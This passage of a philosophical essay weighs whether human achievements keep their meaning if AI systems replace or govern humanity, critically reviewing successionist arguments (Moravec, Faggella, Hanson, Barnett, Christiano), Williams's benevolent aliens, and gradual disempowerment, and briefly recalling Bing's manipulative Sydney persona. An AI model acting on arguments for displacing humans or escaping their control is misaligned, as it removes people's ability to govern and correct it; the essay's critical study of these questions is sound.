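4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide a collective afterlife of the kind that sustains meaning.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

The first premise rests on Scheffler's doomsday and infertility cases, and Danaher does not expect to persuade anyone who is unmoved by them. He concludes that we have a reason to create such beings, though other considerations could outweigh it, and he does not ask anyone to stop having children. The reason is based on the benefit to us rather than to them, since their existence would make our lives more meaningful now, provided that humanity was committed to creating them and likely to succeed.

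Danaher spends most of his effort on the fourth premise. Artificial heirs could be tireless and less prone to weakness of will, so they might get further with science and art than our children would. They would not need oxygen or fear radiation, and they could live long enough to travel between stars, so they could outlast the Earth. Nobody would have to give birth to them, and they might never feel pain. Danaher isn't sure that a longer future makes our lives more meaningful, but he treats it as insurance, because a chain of generations with no end in sight is better if Johnston's Ponzi objection has any force. On Kauppinen's view, this insurance would do little for most projects, because each has a horizon beyond which further generations add nothing to its point.

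### From "human" to "human-like"

Scheffler wrote about human beings, whereas Danaher defines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings". He defends the change with the infertility case. The end of humanity dismays us even if we have no children, so future people must matter to us because of something we share with strangers, rather than because they are our biological offspring. That could be membership of *Homo sapiens*, but Danaher finds it more plausible that these strangers matter because they would think and value as we do, and would build on our knowledge, art and traditions.

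We cannot use the infertility case to decide between these candidates, because the people who would never be born would have been human and would have inherited our culture. In Kauppinen's Reset Event, the people who come afterwards are human but inherit none of our culture. If he is right that this would be about as demoralising as doomsday, being human is not enough, though it might still be necessary.

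Danaher tests that too, by imagining that the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and that a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause much the same despair as Scheffler's original case. But his test has the same defect as Scheffler's, because we would be sorry for the victims whoever they were. The beings like Data are also the only heirs available, and people can be desperate to keep a second-best when they have nothing else.

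A better test would compare an infertile world in which nobody follows the last humans with one in which Data's kind does. Many people who are moved by Scheffler's case would probably find the second world much less bleak, which supports Danaher. They could then compare that world with one that has the same music and science but in which humans go on having children. Anyone who still prefers the world with children gives some weight to the heirs being human.

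Some philosophers and psychologists hold that our bodies shape how we think. If so, machines might never share our values. Danaher replies that engineers could give machines bodies that interact with the world much as ours do. He adds that the pursuit of knowledge, the making of art and the relief of suffering have little to do with our biology, and that what the machines could achieve might make up for any values they lacked.

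The claim about biology works well for number theory but badly for cancer research, because heirs who cannot get cancer do not need a cure. Similarly, the last cooks in Louisiana could not pass on their gumbo to successors who do not eat. Artificial heirs might keep such things in a museum and be fascinated by them, but the researchers and cooks were not working for that.

Danaher argues that we cannot be certain that other humans are conscious and have to infer it from how they behave. If artificial offspring behave like us, he thinks, the chance that they feel nothing should worry us no more than the chance that our grandchildren will feel nothing. But our grandchildren will have brains like ours, which is further evidence that they will have experiences like ours. Engineers can train a machine to behave like a conscious being whether or not it is one. If people wrongly assumed that such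 machines were conscious, they would have spent their efforts on the uninhabited society that Bostrom fears.

### What the heirs would have to care about

Even if AI systems were certainly conscious, Danaher's argument would cover only some of them. He requires that they share something like our values, and he says in a footnote that their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it. If they were drastically different from us, they might no longer care about our projects. A conscious and contented AI with no interest in anything humans had done would not be an heir in his sense, and its existence would not help make a physicist's life meaningful.

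This creates a tension with his fourth premise. The heirs are supposed to be better than our children because they can do more, but he is less confident that they will want what we want as their abilities grow. AI systems are already well beyond the normal human range in mathematics. Greater ability need not bring different values, as prodigies often love what their less gifted teachers taught them to love, but nobody can assume that it will preserve the old ones.

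The argument also doesn't show that losing control would be harmless. Danaher hopes that artificial and biological offspring will live side by side as equals. He answers worries about dangerous machines by saying that we should proceed carefully and need not hurry, because we already have children to succeed us, but people who have lost control of an AI system can't follow that advice.

### From *Mind Children* to a New York symposium

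Successionists, who hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to take humanity's place, often require less of the heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view a lasting image, machines as our children, in *Mind Children* (1988), which predicted that thinking machines would inherit human culture and carry on its evolution without us. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the work on gradual disempowerment, quotes Moravec, who was not very alarmed by the machines because he considered them our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form".

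At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Philosophers had used the word, usually spelled "speciesist", for people who discount animals' suffering merely because animals are not human. Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human. Two years later Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he thought humanity could either merge with the machines or serve as their "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, not entities to replace them.

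Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, holds that the universe is heading toward greater intelligence and professes no special loyalty to biological life. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and wise that they would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. He held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026).

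Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. He suggested that we should let AI systems carry the flame if they could take it further and have experiences more blissful than any of ours. Not all his guests wanted humanity to disappear. Some hoped people would merge with machines, though a biologist there thought only a select group would manage it.

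Scott Alexander doubts that many people will merge with AI. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he points out that surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants this. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Then the programs improved until the grandmaster added nothing. Alexander expects that by the time anyone can merge with an AI, the human part will add nothing either.

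### Whether humanity lives on in its training data

Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived. The researcher reasoned that AI systems had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in a sense live on.

The economist Robin Hanson defends a stricter version of this in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, something's descendants are whatever later things it causes to resemble itself. DNA is only one way this happens. Novelists have descendants in the writers they influence, and he counts AI systems as literally our descendants because they are inheriting as much of our culture as they can. He admits that if you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, those are your descendants too by this definition. He thinks descendants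 deserve more support the more features they inherit and the further they are likely to spread. One reader objected that extending a word to cover both children and AI systems does not give us a reason to care about both.

Descending from someone, remembering their work and valuing it are three different things. A great-grandson of Johann Sebastian Bach who hated music would still be descended from him. A librarian who knows the catalogue number of every cantata but finds them all tedious preserves the memory of his work. Most of the singers in Bach Collegium Japan, an ensemble founded in Kobe in 1990, have no family connection with Leipzig, but they think the cantatas are worth singing and have recorded all the sacred ones. Bach would surely have chosen the singers as heirs to his music if he could have picked from these three.

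Training on human text guarantees causal descent. It usually also produces something like memory, but an uneven one, because models learn a great deal about people who wrote or were written about and almost nothing about the masons who built Cologne Cathedral. Training on this text does not guarantee endorsement, since it includes both the speeches of abolitionists and the ledgers of slave traders, and a model learns to predict both. Which of them the model favours depends largely on what its developers do after this training.

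The memory may also last only one generation of AI systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned partly from games between human players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. If AI systems design later systems in the same way, they may stop using human writing after the early ones.

So the researcher was right that something would survive, but descent alone is worth little. It ensures that human works have effects, but even kicking a pebble has effects. Memory lets someone appreciate the works, and endorsement would lead an AI system to perform the cantatas or finish a line of research for the reasons people began it. A system that killed everyone and knew our literature by heart would be like a burglar who murders a family and then reads their diaries. He would know them better than most of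 their neighbours did, but nobody would say that the family's spirit lived on in him.

### Two stories and an alien fleet

Alexander tells two stories about a future without human rule. In the optimistic one, AI systems have recognisable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully with humans for a while, and some humans and machines merge. The confederacy they form settles the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. Its members remember those humans fondly. They still have art, political squabbles and monuments to the great robots of the past, though their art would mean no more to us than James Joyce's *Ulysses* would to a caveman. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious system kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, including the paper on which people recorded their history.

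He expects something in between, and would judge it by whether the AI systems are conscious, whether they are distinct individuals, and whether they care about art, science and philosophy. They could study physics without caring about it, because even a machine built only to make paperclips would need physics to make them. An interest in music is less certain, because humans may enjoy music only because of an accident in how their brains developed.

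The science in the optimistic story could continue ours even though nobody today could follow it. A Babylonian scribe who solved quadratic equations could not follow a modern algebra seminar, yet the seminar continues something that scribes like him began. His ability to follow it matters less than the unbroken series of people between them, who each understood the previous stage and thought it worth developing. The machines in this story could extend that series.

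Alexander feels some resistance to AI replacing humanity, even if everything goes well. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes of their own, and they are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. Alexander argues that this would not be speciesism, just as it was not racism for Native Americans to resist English colonists, because everyone has rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI systems that did not want to replace us by force.

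This explains why a violent takeover would be wrong, but not why human works would be worth less afterwards. When Roman troops sacked Corinth in 146 BC, they killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Romans also admired Greek sculpture so much that we know many lost statues only through their copies. That admiration does not excuse the massacre, but the sculptures were no less fine because of it. However, treating people decently is one of the human projects that Masny says we can never finish. Beings who exterminated us would not have taken up that project, so they would not be heirs to our ethics, even if they carried on our physics.

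In the optimistic story, humans may die out because they find robots better company than each other. This violates nobody's rights, so anyone who still objects needs a different reason. *Against Against Handover*, a later essay by Alexander, distinguishes the replacement of humans from a proposal that humans should survive and let AI systems govern on their behalf. Alexander opposes replacement but finds the proposal plausible.

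### Valuable to whom

Samuel objects to the idea that we should step aside for something more valuable. She argues that value is "always value to someone", not something judged from a cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good reply to Faggella's torch metaphor, because he invites us to compare humans with machines as if we were neither. But it does not rule out artificial heirs, because if an AI system loved *View of Delft*, the painting would have value to someone. Danaher could accept everything she says, since his argument is about what future beings would do for us. She leaves open whether we care more about our species or about the things it has done.

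In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery grants that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to defend. She objects to AIs replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She attributes this preference to biology, which explains it but doesn't justify it, since some people would say the same about their dislike of foreigners.

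A better defence of partiality appeals to love. Parents would refuse to exchange their daughter for a kinder and cleverer girl, because they love her rather than a list of her qualities. Someone can love humanity in the same way. But families also adopt, and people who had worked beside conscious machines for a century might come to think of them as kin. Partiality also concerns whom to favour, not what their works are worth. A Frenchwoman may want the *Mona Lisa* to stay in Paris without thinking it would be a worse painting in Tokyo.

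Matthew Barnett, an economist who criticises the usual case for slowing AI development, thinks that preferring human heirs to AI ones reflects a bias. He expects advanced AI systems to matter morally, and argues that they should not count for less because they run on silicon or learn through training instead of evolving. He would regard the death of every human as a devastating tragedy, but denies that it would destroy nearly all future value, because a flourishing AI civilisation could follow. He therefore sees less reason to sacrifice the lives that faster medical progress could save for a slight reduction in the risk of human extinction. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that people underrate such a civilisation because they picture every AI that does not share human goals as a paperclip maximiser.

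Barnett is right that pain in a silicon mind would be as bad as the same pain in ours, but whether a being matters is a separate question from whether it is our heir. A faithful digital copy of a mathematician's mind would be an heir to her work even though it ran on silicon. If a carbon-based alien had no curiosity about us, it would not be our heir, however much its happiness mattered. Barnett's argument also doesn't refute Panickssery, who can agree that AI systems matter and still prefer her own kind, just as she can prefer her relatives while agreeing that strangers matter as much.

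### Which AI systems we should be glad of

Barnett quotes an opponent, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, on the common feeling that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AI systems with children. In a 2018 essay, he argued that it is just as realistic to compare them with companies, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some equivalent of profit.

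Christiano distinguishes between caring about an AI system's welfare and being happy with what it wants. It might be wrong to make a conscious system suffer, but we could still have good reason not to let it run the world. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two, especially once companies can build machines that are very good at winning sympathy. He fears that anyone who doubted whether an automated company such as PepsiCo deserved power would look like a monster.

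He calls an AI system a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. The gamble is worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90,

so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than 90. Christiano guessed that unaligned systems flourishing on their own terms would recover about a quarter of the value that people lost by failing to build an aligned one. He was very unsure, and thought that with more reflection he might lower this to nothing or raise it above 90 per cent.

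He still believes that some unaligned systems would pass. In his deliberately outlandish example, engineers simulate the evolution of life on a planet until a civilisation appears, check whether its members would be generous to others in the same position, and, if so, hand over the real world to them. If every generous civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect exchange homes instead of risking extinction. Even so, he would much prefer an aligned AI, because people who keep control can go on thinking and hand it over later if they still want to.

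Christiano's standard concerns what the successors would do with the universe, not how they would regard our past. The simulated civilisation might be kind and wise and produce superb music without ever having heard of Bach. It could be a good successor by his test, but Kauppinen would still count its succession as another Reset Event. Faggella's flame of consciousness has the same gap, because it could burn very brightly in beings who did not know that Cologne Cathedral had ever existed.

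### What heirs could not make up for

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some philosophers think only the process can be bad. These philosophers would see nothing bad in the result if an AI system persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children. Others think extinction would also be bad because of what the world would lose once we were gone, such as future happiness, unfinished science and the art in decaying museums.

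Torres mostly accepts the first view but still thinks that an AI system that killed everyone would cause the worst catastrophe possible. More than eight billion people would die. They might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because nobody could comfort them with the thought that it wasn't the end of the world. Conscious heirs who loved our art might make up for some of the losses on the second list, but not for any of the deaths.

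Torres also warns that the word "humanity" can hide this disagreement. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. By that definition, an AI system could kill every human without causing human extinction. Two people who both say we must prevent human extinction may therefore want opposite things.

The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear war, feared that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had already died, because with nobody left to remember them, it would be as though they had never lived. AI systems that remembered us could prevent this, even if they did not care much about us. But Anders exaggerated the harm, because being forgotten takes nothing away from the lives the dead led.

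### Why the idea spreads, and what the dead would have wanted

Kulveit asks why successionism attracts people and says he is leaving aside whether it is true. Many people who build AI systems know the arguments that their work is dangerous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad. A story in which the machines are our children and their builders are heroes relieves both kinds of discomfort, so he expects it to spread whatever its merits. One critic replied that someone could write a similar essay about the appeal of AI safety, and that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' motives before answering their arguments. Kulveit's explanation may be correct, but it would not show that successionism is false, because true beliefs can also be comforting.

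There is better evidence about what the public expects than about what it would welcome. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. The poll does not measure how many people would approve of being replaced, since someone can expect extinction and dread it. Samuel thinks the average person would find the idea repugnant, and she is probably right, though this is her impression and not a survey result.

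Kulveit opposes successionism, and one of the arguments he lists in an appendix is that countless generations struggled and sacrificed to get us here, so going extinct would betray them. By Portmore's test, whether it would betray them depends on what they sacrificed for. A mother who went hungry in 1316 so that her children could eat got what she wanted if they survived the famine. If she wanted her family line to continue for as long as the world did, AI systems that admired human music would not fulfill that wish, however many of them there were.

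Some of the masons who built Cologne Cathedral presumably hoped that people would pray there until the Last Judgement. Many visitors now come only to look, so human heirs have not given the masons everything they hoped for. A conscious AI that admired the vaulting would be doing the same as these visitors. The masons would almost certainly have said that a machine has no soul and that its prayers did not count, even if an AI that knelt and prayed might seem to come closer to what they wanted.

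## Good rulers who are not human: does it matter who governs?

Suppose that AI systems govern the Earth well. People live long, healthy lives, go to Mass in Cologne Cathedral if they want to, and crowd into the museums at weekends. But they decide nothing important and can't remove their rulers. Human works still have a human audience, so we don't have to decide whether a machine can pray. If the works have lost value, it can only be because humans no longer govern.

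### Bernard Williams's aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined rulers like these in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He was defending people who care about human beings simply because they are human. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of this attitude, considers it a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that when we hear human beings are trapped in a burning building, we don't need to know anything else about them before we try to rescue them. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could matter, and that what people do has significance only from a human point of view, or perhaps from that of other creatures whose opinion we could respect.

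He then imagines that such creatures arrive. Hostile aliens pose no great moral puzzle, because we would defend ourselves. In his harder case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking, with far more experience than we have of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence makes such societies unstable, so they take charge and painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our "cultural and other peculiarities". Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group defending its identity against a group that wants to absorb it.

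Williams says the aliens might go further and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Collaborators who believe in moral principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they felt reluctant, they could not rule out that their reluctance was just another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

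*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) discusses the answers of two critics. Singer replied in 2009 that he was on the side that does what is right, though he thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever need to remove our species. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen told Singer he knew of no utilitarian who would fight for the aliens. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer said, but he added that the aliens would have to be wiser than us, give full weight to human interests and get their calculations right. Cowen objected that these aliens were nicer than the ones he had described, who were merely happier than humans.

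Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher, argued that self-interest could justify resistance even if morality required people to give way. He also thought we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that Savulescu does not address Williams's question, which was whether an impartial morality could justify resistance. Grau adds that Savulescu says little about the aliens who would only manage us.

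Savulescu later helped develop a version of Williams's idea that he found more plausible. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) imagine someone who can save either two drowning strangers or his brother. He may save his brother, but if the third person were also a stranger, he could not justify choosing that person over the other two because that person was of his own race. Belonging to the same group is therefore not enough to justify favouring someone, and the attachment has to be valuable in some way. A history of building, singing and arguing together for thousands of years would be a better basis for loyalty to humanity than shared DNA.

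These philosophers disagree about what people should do when the aliens arrive, but none of their answers implies that the arrival makes the *Iliad* a worse poem. If human works have significance from a human point of view, as Williams holds, that significance depends on people still having that point of view, whoever governs them. The managing aliens could threaten that point of view. If they decided that the *Iliad* made young men warlike, they might painlessly remove our taste for it, and people could then translate every line without seeing why anyone had loved the poem.

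### How people could lose influence without a conquest

AI systems could come to govern without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on them. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and governments rely on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Even autocrats need most people to cooperate. If AI systems did the work and paid the taxes, governments would have much less reason to listen to citizens.

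Their account of culture is the part most relevant to the works of the past. Recipes, songs and beliefs have always needed people to remember them and pass them on, so a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now create, spread and choose between such things, and could eventually become their main audience. Culture might then favour whatever machines can easily understand and pass on.

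Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. People shared their conversations with it, news organisations wrote about it, and the stories ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

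In a milder outcome, human culture would flourish more than ever but still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists combine traditional methods with new techniques and reach wider audiences online, but who have little influence in the states around them. They do not think this outcome is obviously bad in itself, though it would leave people less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideas. The Crow elders belonged to a people in roughly this position, and they could still recognise Joseph Medicine Crow's war deeds as coups and honour them.

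*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. But people who were losing their jobs and their say in politics might well interrupt that progress. The argument about incentives still raises a problem for any hope of good rule, because an AI government would have to treat people well without needing anything from them.

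One story posted online imagines that it matters who governs. In 2078 an eighty-one-year-old wakes to coffee in a cabin in the Colorado mountains. Wolves have returned to the forest, and small drones pass overhead, perhaps counting elk. A visiting granddaughter sometimes leaves for weeks to help plant kelp forests, and she mentions that a machine called the Orchestra has released a new symphony. The narrator is healthy, completely irrelevant to how the world runs, and fine with that. The story compares such rulers to park rangers, not zookeepers. A ranger looks after the whole park and mostly leaves the animals alone, whereas a zookeeper decides what they eat and where they sleep.

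### A place in someone else's plan

The rangers presumably have purposes of their own, and keeping humans might serve them. In *The Absurd* (reprinted in 1979), Nagel argues that learning that other creatures were raising us for food would not give our lives meaning. We would still not know whether those creatures' lives had any significance, and even if they saw a point in our lives because we were their food, that would not give us a reason to see one.

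Nagel admits that serving God, a state or a revolution is usually different, because people can come to feel that the larger cause is part of them. But they can step back and doubt its point, just as they can with their own lives. So if AI rulers truthfully told us that human contentment was essential to their great project, that alone would not make our lives meaningful.

Such a plan also seems unlikely to take meaning away from what people had already done. Suppose we discovered that breeders had been raising humans for meat since the Stone Age. The news would be horrifying, but a doctor who relieved a child's pain in 1950 would still have done something worthwhile, because relieving pain, like taking aspirin in Nagel's example, needs no further purpose.

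### What good rulers could take away

People under AI rule would lose something even if it made them rich. Kulveit and colleagues say humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, an enormous loss even if living standards never fell. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, nobody in the Colorado story is free, however rarely the drones interfere with anyone.

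The fate of unfinished projects would depend on their aims. Medical researchers who wanted patients to recover might get everything they had hoped for, and sooner, but a mathematician who wanted people to find the next proof might not. People who were trying to extend democracy would have to give up, because no reform would return important decisions to voters.

A change of government affects finished works much less. Beethoven meant to name his Third Symphony after Napoleon Bonaparte, whom he admired as a champion of the French Revolution. When he heard in 1804 that Napoleon had made himself emperor, he scratched the name off the title page of a copy so hard that he left a hole. The change of government made him ashamed of the dedication, but it did not make the symphony any worse. A proof is affected even less. Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime is valid under any government,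 including one run by machines.

### Achievements of self-government

If AI rule could lower the worth of any finished achievement, it would most likely be one meant to let people govern themselves. In 1838 British radicals published the People's Charter, which demanded a vote for every man, secret ballots, pay for members of parliament and three other reforms. The following year several thousand of the Charter's supporters, known as Chartists, marched on the Welsh town of Newport, and soldiers shot about twenty of them dead. Five of the six demands had become law by 1918, but the sixth, for annual elections, never did.

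Good AI rulers might leave all of this in place. People could still vote by secret ballot for paid members of a parliament, but that parliament might decide only minor matters, such as the colour of park benches. The five reforms would remain in law but would no longer do what the Chartists wanted them for. A change of rulers could not do this to Euclid's proofs or Beethoven's symphonies, because they are not a means of ruling.

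Even so, the Chartists' success would not become a failure. By then, the reforms would have given generations of British people some say in how they lived, and AI rule could end that benefit but not undo the years in which people had enjoyed it. Similarly, Athenian citizens (a minority of the city's adults, since women and slaves had no vote) governed themselves for most of the period between about 508 and 322 BC, when a Macedonian general ended the democracy by restricting political rights to the wealthier men. He could not undo what the Athenians of 450 BC had achieved, which was to govern themselves without a king.

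The difficulty is greatest for people who sacrificed themselves to make popular government permanent. If a man marched on Newport so that no one would ever again rule the British without their consent, then by Portmore's test AI rule would leave his sacrifice at least partly unredeemed, though it would not if he marched so that his grandchildren could vote. This is the best case for thinking that later government can affect the worth of a past deed, but it depends on his aim, and a human dictator could also defeat the first aim.

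It might also matter how people lost power. Even if they voted to hand it over permanently, the vote might not count as a last achievement of self-government. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot sell themselves into slavery in the name of freedom, because the sale gives up the freedom that justified leaving the choice to them. A permanent handover by referendum looks similar, and it would also bind people not yet born. On Moore's view, the history of democracy might then be worse as a whole, although the Chartists' part in it would be worth as much as before.

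The abolition of slavery is less likely than democracy to lose its value under good AI rulers. A woman who escaped from a plantation in 1850 wanted to make sure that nobody could sell her children or take her wages. Human governments still fail to protect everyone from such abuses, and AI rulers could do better. The International Labour Organization estimated that almost 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. If she objected to having any master at all, as Pettit's account of freedom would suggest, even benevolent AI rule would partly defeat her cause, though it would not take back the years she had spent in freedom.

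Human rule could conflict with the abolitionists' cause too. Chin and colleagues summarise the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that controlling oneself is usually good, but controlling others, as in slavery, is not. If some AI systems were conscious and had aims of their own, people could hardly keep them permanently obedient and claim to honour the abolitionists.

### Most people never governed anything

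Most of the people who made the things we admire had no more political power than the narrator in Colorado. In 1717 the Duke of Weimar jailed Johann Sebastian Bach for almost four weeks because Bach had insisted too stubbornly on leaving for another job. The organ music Bach had written in the duke's service is no worse because the duke jailed him. Bach also had no say in what happened to his works after his death. His heirs divided the manuscripts, his eldest son sold some when he was short of money, and about a hundred cantatas have probably disappeared.

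Chin and colleagues report that some writers go further and say humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. If this were true, humans would have no less control under AI rule than they have now.

The reply is right about finished works. If Bach's music kept its worth under dukes and town councils that he could not remove, it is unclear why it should lose any under machines that we could not remove. It would be strange if the music owed any of its value to the fact that the duke who jailed Bach was human.

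The reply is weaker as a defence of AI rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people without a vote still had influence because their rulers needed them. Peasants could refuse to pay, soldiers could desert and workers could strike. People could also gain power that they had never had, as the Chartists' descendants did. Under AI systems that did not depend on people and that nobody could remove, people would lose both this influence and the chance to gain power. However, that loss would harm the people living then rather than Bach.

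### Whether the works would be safer

Human governments have a poor record of looking after human achievements. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, of which seven survive complete. Allied bombs hit Cologne Cathedral fourteen times during the Second World War. In March 2009 the city's archive collapsed beside a tunnel that contractors were digging for an underground railway, killing two people and burying about 90 per cent of a collection that went back more than a thousand years. Restorers recovered most of it, but much of it was badly damaged. AI rulers who prevented wars and supervised construction properly could do far better.

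They would also make everything depend on one custodian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under human rule a tenth of the surviving works disappear every century. After a thousand years, the share that remains is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent.

Suppose that AI rulers lose only 1 per cent per century, but that in every century there is a 5 per cent chance that they stop caring and discard everything. The expected share is then

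(0.99 × 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 54 per cent.

AI rule does better on average, but it brings a 40 per cent chance of losing every work. Human neglect has seldom been so thorough, because many independent owners kept copies. Lucretius's poem *On the Nature of Things* had almost vanished when an Italian book-hunter found a copy in a monastery in 1417. AI rulers could reduce the risk by letting people keep copies, but people could not force them to allow this.

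Even well-meaning rulers might not keep human works, and the more impartial they were, the less we could count on them to keep any particular one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose builders could put up a more beautiful pyramid, but only on the same spot. On Cohen's view, we might have sufficient reason to keep the old one. A ruler who cared only about the total happiness of everyone affected, like the aliens Singer would support, would have to replace it if the new pyramid pleased people enough to outweigh their regret at the loss.

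Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh his bias, and Pugh and colleagues suspect that the bias may be only a preference for whatever happens to exist. That suspicion is less convincing for works with a history. If the pyramid is valuable for its own sake partly because Egyptians hauled its blocks into place more than four thousand years ago, the replacement would lack that value however beautiful it was. Replacing the pyramid would not diminish the workers' achievement, but the world would lose what they made.

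### The audience of history

Even if every pyramid were safe, people might want more than to visit them. In *Does meaning require authorship?* (2026), Théophile Gervet responds to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay about AI by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Gervet accepts that AI could come to drive much of science and the economy. But he thinks many people find meaning in causing good things, not only in enjoying them. A scientist wants to make the discovery, and a doctor wants to save the patient. He fears that what people do will stop mattering, not that they will run out of things to do. He asks whether humans could still shape history or would only watch it, and whether watching would be enough. He closes with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's 1958 warning that the modern age might end in the "deadliest, most sterile passivity history has ever known".

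Most people have had little influence on history, yet they have raised children, run shops and taught classes that would have gone badly without them. Much of this could continue under AI rule. The granddaughter in Colorado is a doubtful case, because if machines could plant the kelp faster without her, they may be letting her help as a parent lets a child stir the cake mix. But when she visits her grandparent, no machine could take her place at the breakfast table.

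The narrator's contentment is weak evidence that this would be enough. Williams's aliens could remove the wish to govern along with our other peculiarities, and everyone would then be content. Contentment would be stronger evidence if people had heard the arguments against their rulers, could complain without penalty and still preferred things as they were.

To keep their value, the works of the past mostly need an attentive audience. But people who never attempt anything difficult may become a worse audience, because they will find it harder to tell how difficult a work was to make. A visitor to Cologne Cathedral who has spent a week trying to cut a straight edge on a block of stone sees more in the choir than one who has only read the guidebook. Rulers who meant us well would let people keep attempting difficult work, even if machines could do it far faster.
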